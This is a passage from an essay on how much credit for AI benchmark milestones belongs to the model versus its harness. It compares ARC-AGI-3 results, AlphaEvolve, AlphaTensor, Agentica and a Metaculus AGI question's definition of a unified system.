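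The model still mattered a lot. In the NVIDIA setup, GPT-5.5 reached 50.2%, about 35 points below Sol. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared four versions of a coding-agent harness on the public games, using two models at two reasoning settings. The newer model always scored higher than the older one at the same setting, and more reasoning always helped, adding 6.5 to 22.5 points with GPT-5.4, depending on the harness version. The harness version that checked its work always scored highest, but its lead over the version without that check ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. All four versions gave the model a coding agent, so the study doesn't show how the model would do without one.

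Results from other benchmarks suggest that harness effects are often smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Guo and colleagues looked at public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, for 20 models run in at least three harnesses each. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, while replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex raised the score by 32.6 points. The comparison is rough because the entries differ in prompts and budgets, and few of the harnesses are as bare as ARC Prize's, but it is still a reason not to expect a 70-point gain on puzzle games to recur on other work.

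As with Astra's two scores, how much this objection matters depends on what the judge wants to predict. The 85.1% helps predict how Sol will perform in the NVIDIA kit, but not in a different harness. Reuse makes the system's score more informative about the next task, but it doesn't justify crediting the model with the harness's contribution.

### Milestones that matter for their consequences

The first premise doesn't hold for every milestone. If a bespoke system broke a cipher that most banks use, the banks would have to replace it, even if the system could do nothing else. A narrow system that designed an effective drug would be just as valuable to patients as a general one.

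AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets has smaller consequences of this kind. In three dimensions, the system proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that was hard to analyse. The team simplified it by hand, added a probabilistic argument, and reached a better bound than any previously known. This result became the basis of a new paper by Tao. The bound's value to mathematicians doesn't depend on how well AlphaEvolve does on other problems.

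Reuse matters when someone makes a claim that goes beyond the result itself. It has no bearing on consequences that follow directly from the result. If a system breaks a cipher that banks use, the banks have enough reason to act, whether or not the harness can be reused. But anyone who claims that AI can now break ciphers in general needs evidence from ciphers that the system's designers didn't study.

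### Where ARC Prize, OpenAI and a survey stand

The ARC Prize Foundation gives the most weight to performance without special preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* defines general intelligence as the ability to handle problems nobody specifically designed or trained the system for, and predicts that future general systems won't need task-specific help from outside. The foundation still considers better harnesses economically valuable because they let people automate more tasks, even when they don't represent progress towards general intelligence.

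By September 2026, ARC Prize was using one of its two harnesses to compare models under the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well each model works with its maker's own memory features. ARC Prize can therefore accept a reusable harness while still expecting a general model to manage with very little help.

OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary use. It argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and advises people comparing models to rely on tests that use the settings in its own products. Because the same settings serve every customer, this favours reusable features over benchmark-specific ones, and is no reason to use prompts written for a particular test. It also favours OpenAI's programming interface, which the company recommends for those settings.

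Guo and colleagues argue that whether a harness should be reusable or specialised depends on the layer. They propose a general substrate with domain-specific adapters. The substrate runs code safely, stores files, controls permissions, tracks costs and keeps logs. The adapters determine what the model sees, which actions it can take, what it remembers, and how the harness checks results and recovers from errors. A generic harness takes less engineering but may give too little help where a task is hardest, while a specialised one can reach higher peak performance but may overfit to its benchmark.

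This division helps in judging announcements, because a developer can truthfully call the substrate reusable even when the adapter provides most of the help. In AlphaEvolve, the search loop is part of the substrate and the scoring code is part of an adapter. In Agentica's ARC-AGI-3 entry, the kit is the substrate, and the game interface and prompts form the adapter. Guo and colleagues want developers to test harnesses on held-out tasks, in new domains and with replacement adapters. If a harness kept its advantage when outsiders wrote the adapter, the substrate would deserve more of the credit.

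The line between the layers isn't fixed. The survey places memory among the parts that usually depend on the task, yet OpenAI uses the same memory features for conversation and programming, and those features helped greatly on ARC-AGI-3. So the judge has to find out which parts people reused.

### How a forecasting question defines a unified system

Forecasters need a definition of generality that someone can later use to judge whether a forecast came true. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict a date, and about 1,700 had done so by the end of October 2025. An older version of the page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus), gives terms for resolving the question. Metaculus has since changed at least the title, so anyone forecasting today should read the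 current terms.

In the older version, a "single unified software system" has to pass four tests:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation.
- It must score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
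- It must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means the system is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. According to the page, the aim is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like these, in favour of one that applies to many problems.

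The clause rules out tailoring in how a system's parts fit together but leaves room for tailoring in its training. It clearly excludes four separate programs behind a switch that recognises which test is running, and clearly allows one model in one reusable harness. But a developer could also take an existing model and train it further on exam problems, pronouns and the game. That model would probably count as unified, because it would contain no separate game program and could still explain its answers. Yet it might be no better at a fifth task than before, or even worse.

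A single model with a different handmade harness for each test is harder to classify. The model could explain its reasoning throughout, but people would have specialised the system around it. If such a case were disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote.

Two of the tests limit preparation. One caps the exams in the training data, which limits what Chollet's definition of intelligence calls priors, and the other caps hours of play, which limits experience. Neither cap covers what a designer writes into a harness. A question meant to capture reuse could require the same version of the harness on every test and include a test chosen after the developers have frozen the harness.

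### Four cases compared

The table applies the same four criteria to the main cases. The entries for Agentica distinguish the kit from the ARC-AGI-3 agent that Symbolica built with it.

| Case | Breadth | Marginal human effort | Tailoring | Held-out performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Matrix multiplication, in many sizes | A redesign for any other kind of problem | The moves and scoring fit only matrix multiplication | None on other kinds of problem, which it can't attempt without changes |
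| AlphaEvolve's collection | 67 problems, nearly all searches for an object that a program can score | Up to a few hours of setup on average, with repairs and advice possibly extra | Little in the loop, sometimes a lot in the prompt | 23 improved records, on problems the team chose |
| Agentica | The agent plays one benchmark's games; the kit has also served ARC-AGI-2 | None for another game, a new interface and prompts for another benchmark | Prompts and interface written for ARC-AGI-3 | About 36% on the 22 public games that weren't in the preview, unverified |
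| Astra in both harnesses | 55 hidden games in one format; OpenAI also uses the adapter's memory features elsewhere | None for another game | No game strategies in the official instruction; preparation in training is unknown | 62.7% in the Standard harness, 99.9% in the Provider Adapter |

The judge can check whether reuse changes the verdict on a case by imagining that the same result came from a harness that worked on only one problem, and asking which predictions would change.

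For AlphaTensor, hardly any would, because this is nearly what happened. The new multiplication methods are real discoveries, and anyone can check them with algebra. They show that a trained system can search this space better than people had. DeepMind trained AlphaTensor's network for this one game, so separating the model from the harness wouldn't reveal a more general ability. A user could expect it to do well on another size of matrix. The result gave some hope that people could build similar systems for other problems, but that was a prediction about DeepMind's researchers as much as about AlphaTensor.

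Reuse makes the most difference for AlphaEvolve. Many of its individual results are modest, such as the one sphere it added to the kissing number record in dimension 11. If a bespoke system had produced only that result, few people outside the field would have had reason to revise their expectations. But the same loop made 22 other improvements, so we can estimate how likely it is to make another. A mathematician with similar skill, a similar problem and a program that can score the answers has perhaps a one in three chance of beating the record. The results are stronger evidence about the system when skilled people use it than about the language model itself, because people sometimes supplied the main idea.

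The 36% that Opus 4.6 scored with Agentica would be equally good evidence about the model if Symbolica had written the whole kit for ARC-AGI-3. The similar scores on preview and other games suggest that it would score about as well on a new ARC-AGI-3 game. Symbolica would have to write another agent for a different benchmark, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. That agent was short, so writing another may not take long. The kit's reuse is therefore better evidence of low engineering effort than of a general ability in the model.

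Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is a fair forecast for customers' systems on another game of this type, because customers get the same memory features. If OpenAI had built those features for these games, much of the 37-point difference between Astra's best scores would reflect preparation for the benchmark. At its maximum reasoning setting in the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The lower score, 62.7%, is better evidence about the model alone.

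Running either harness on another game takes no new human work, but it does take computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Fifty-five successes with one harness are strong evidence about a 56th such game, but much weaker evidence about tasks that aren't games, such as a job in which the rules change or nobody can say when the work is finished. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.
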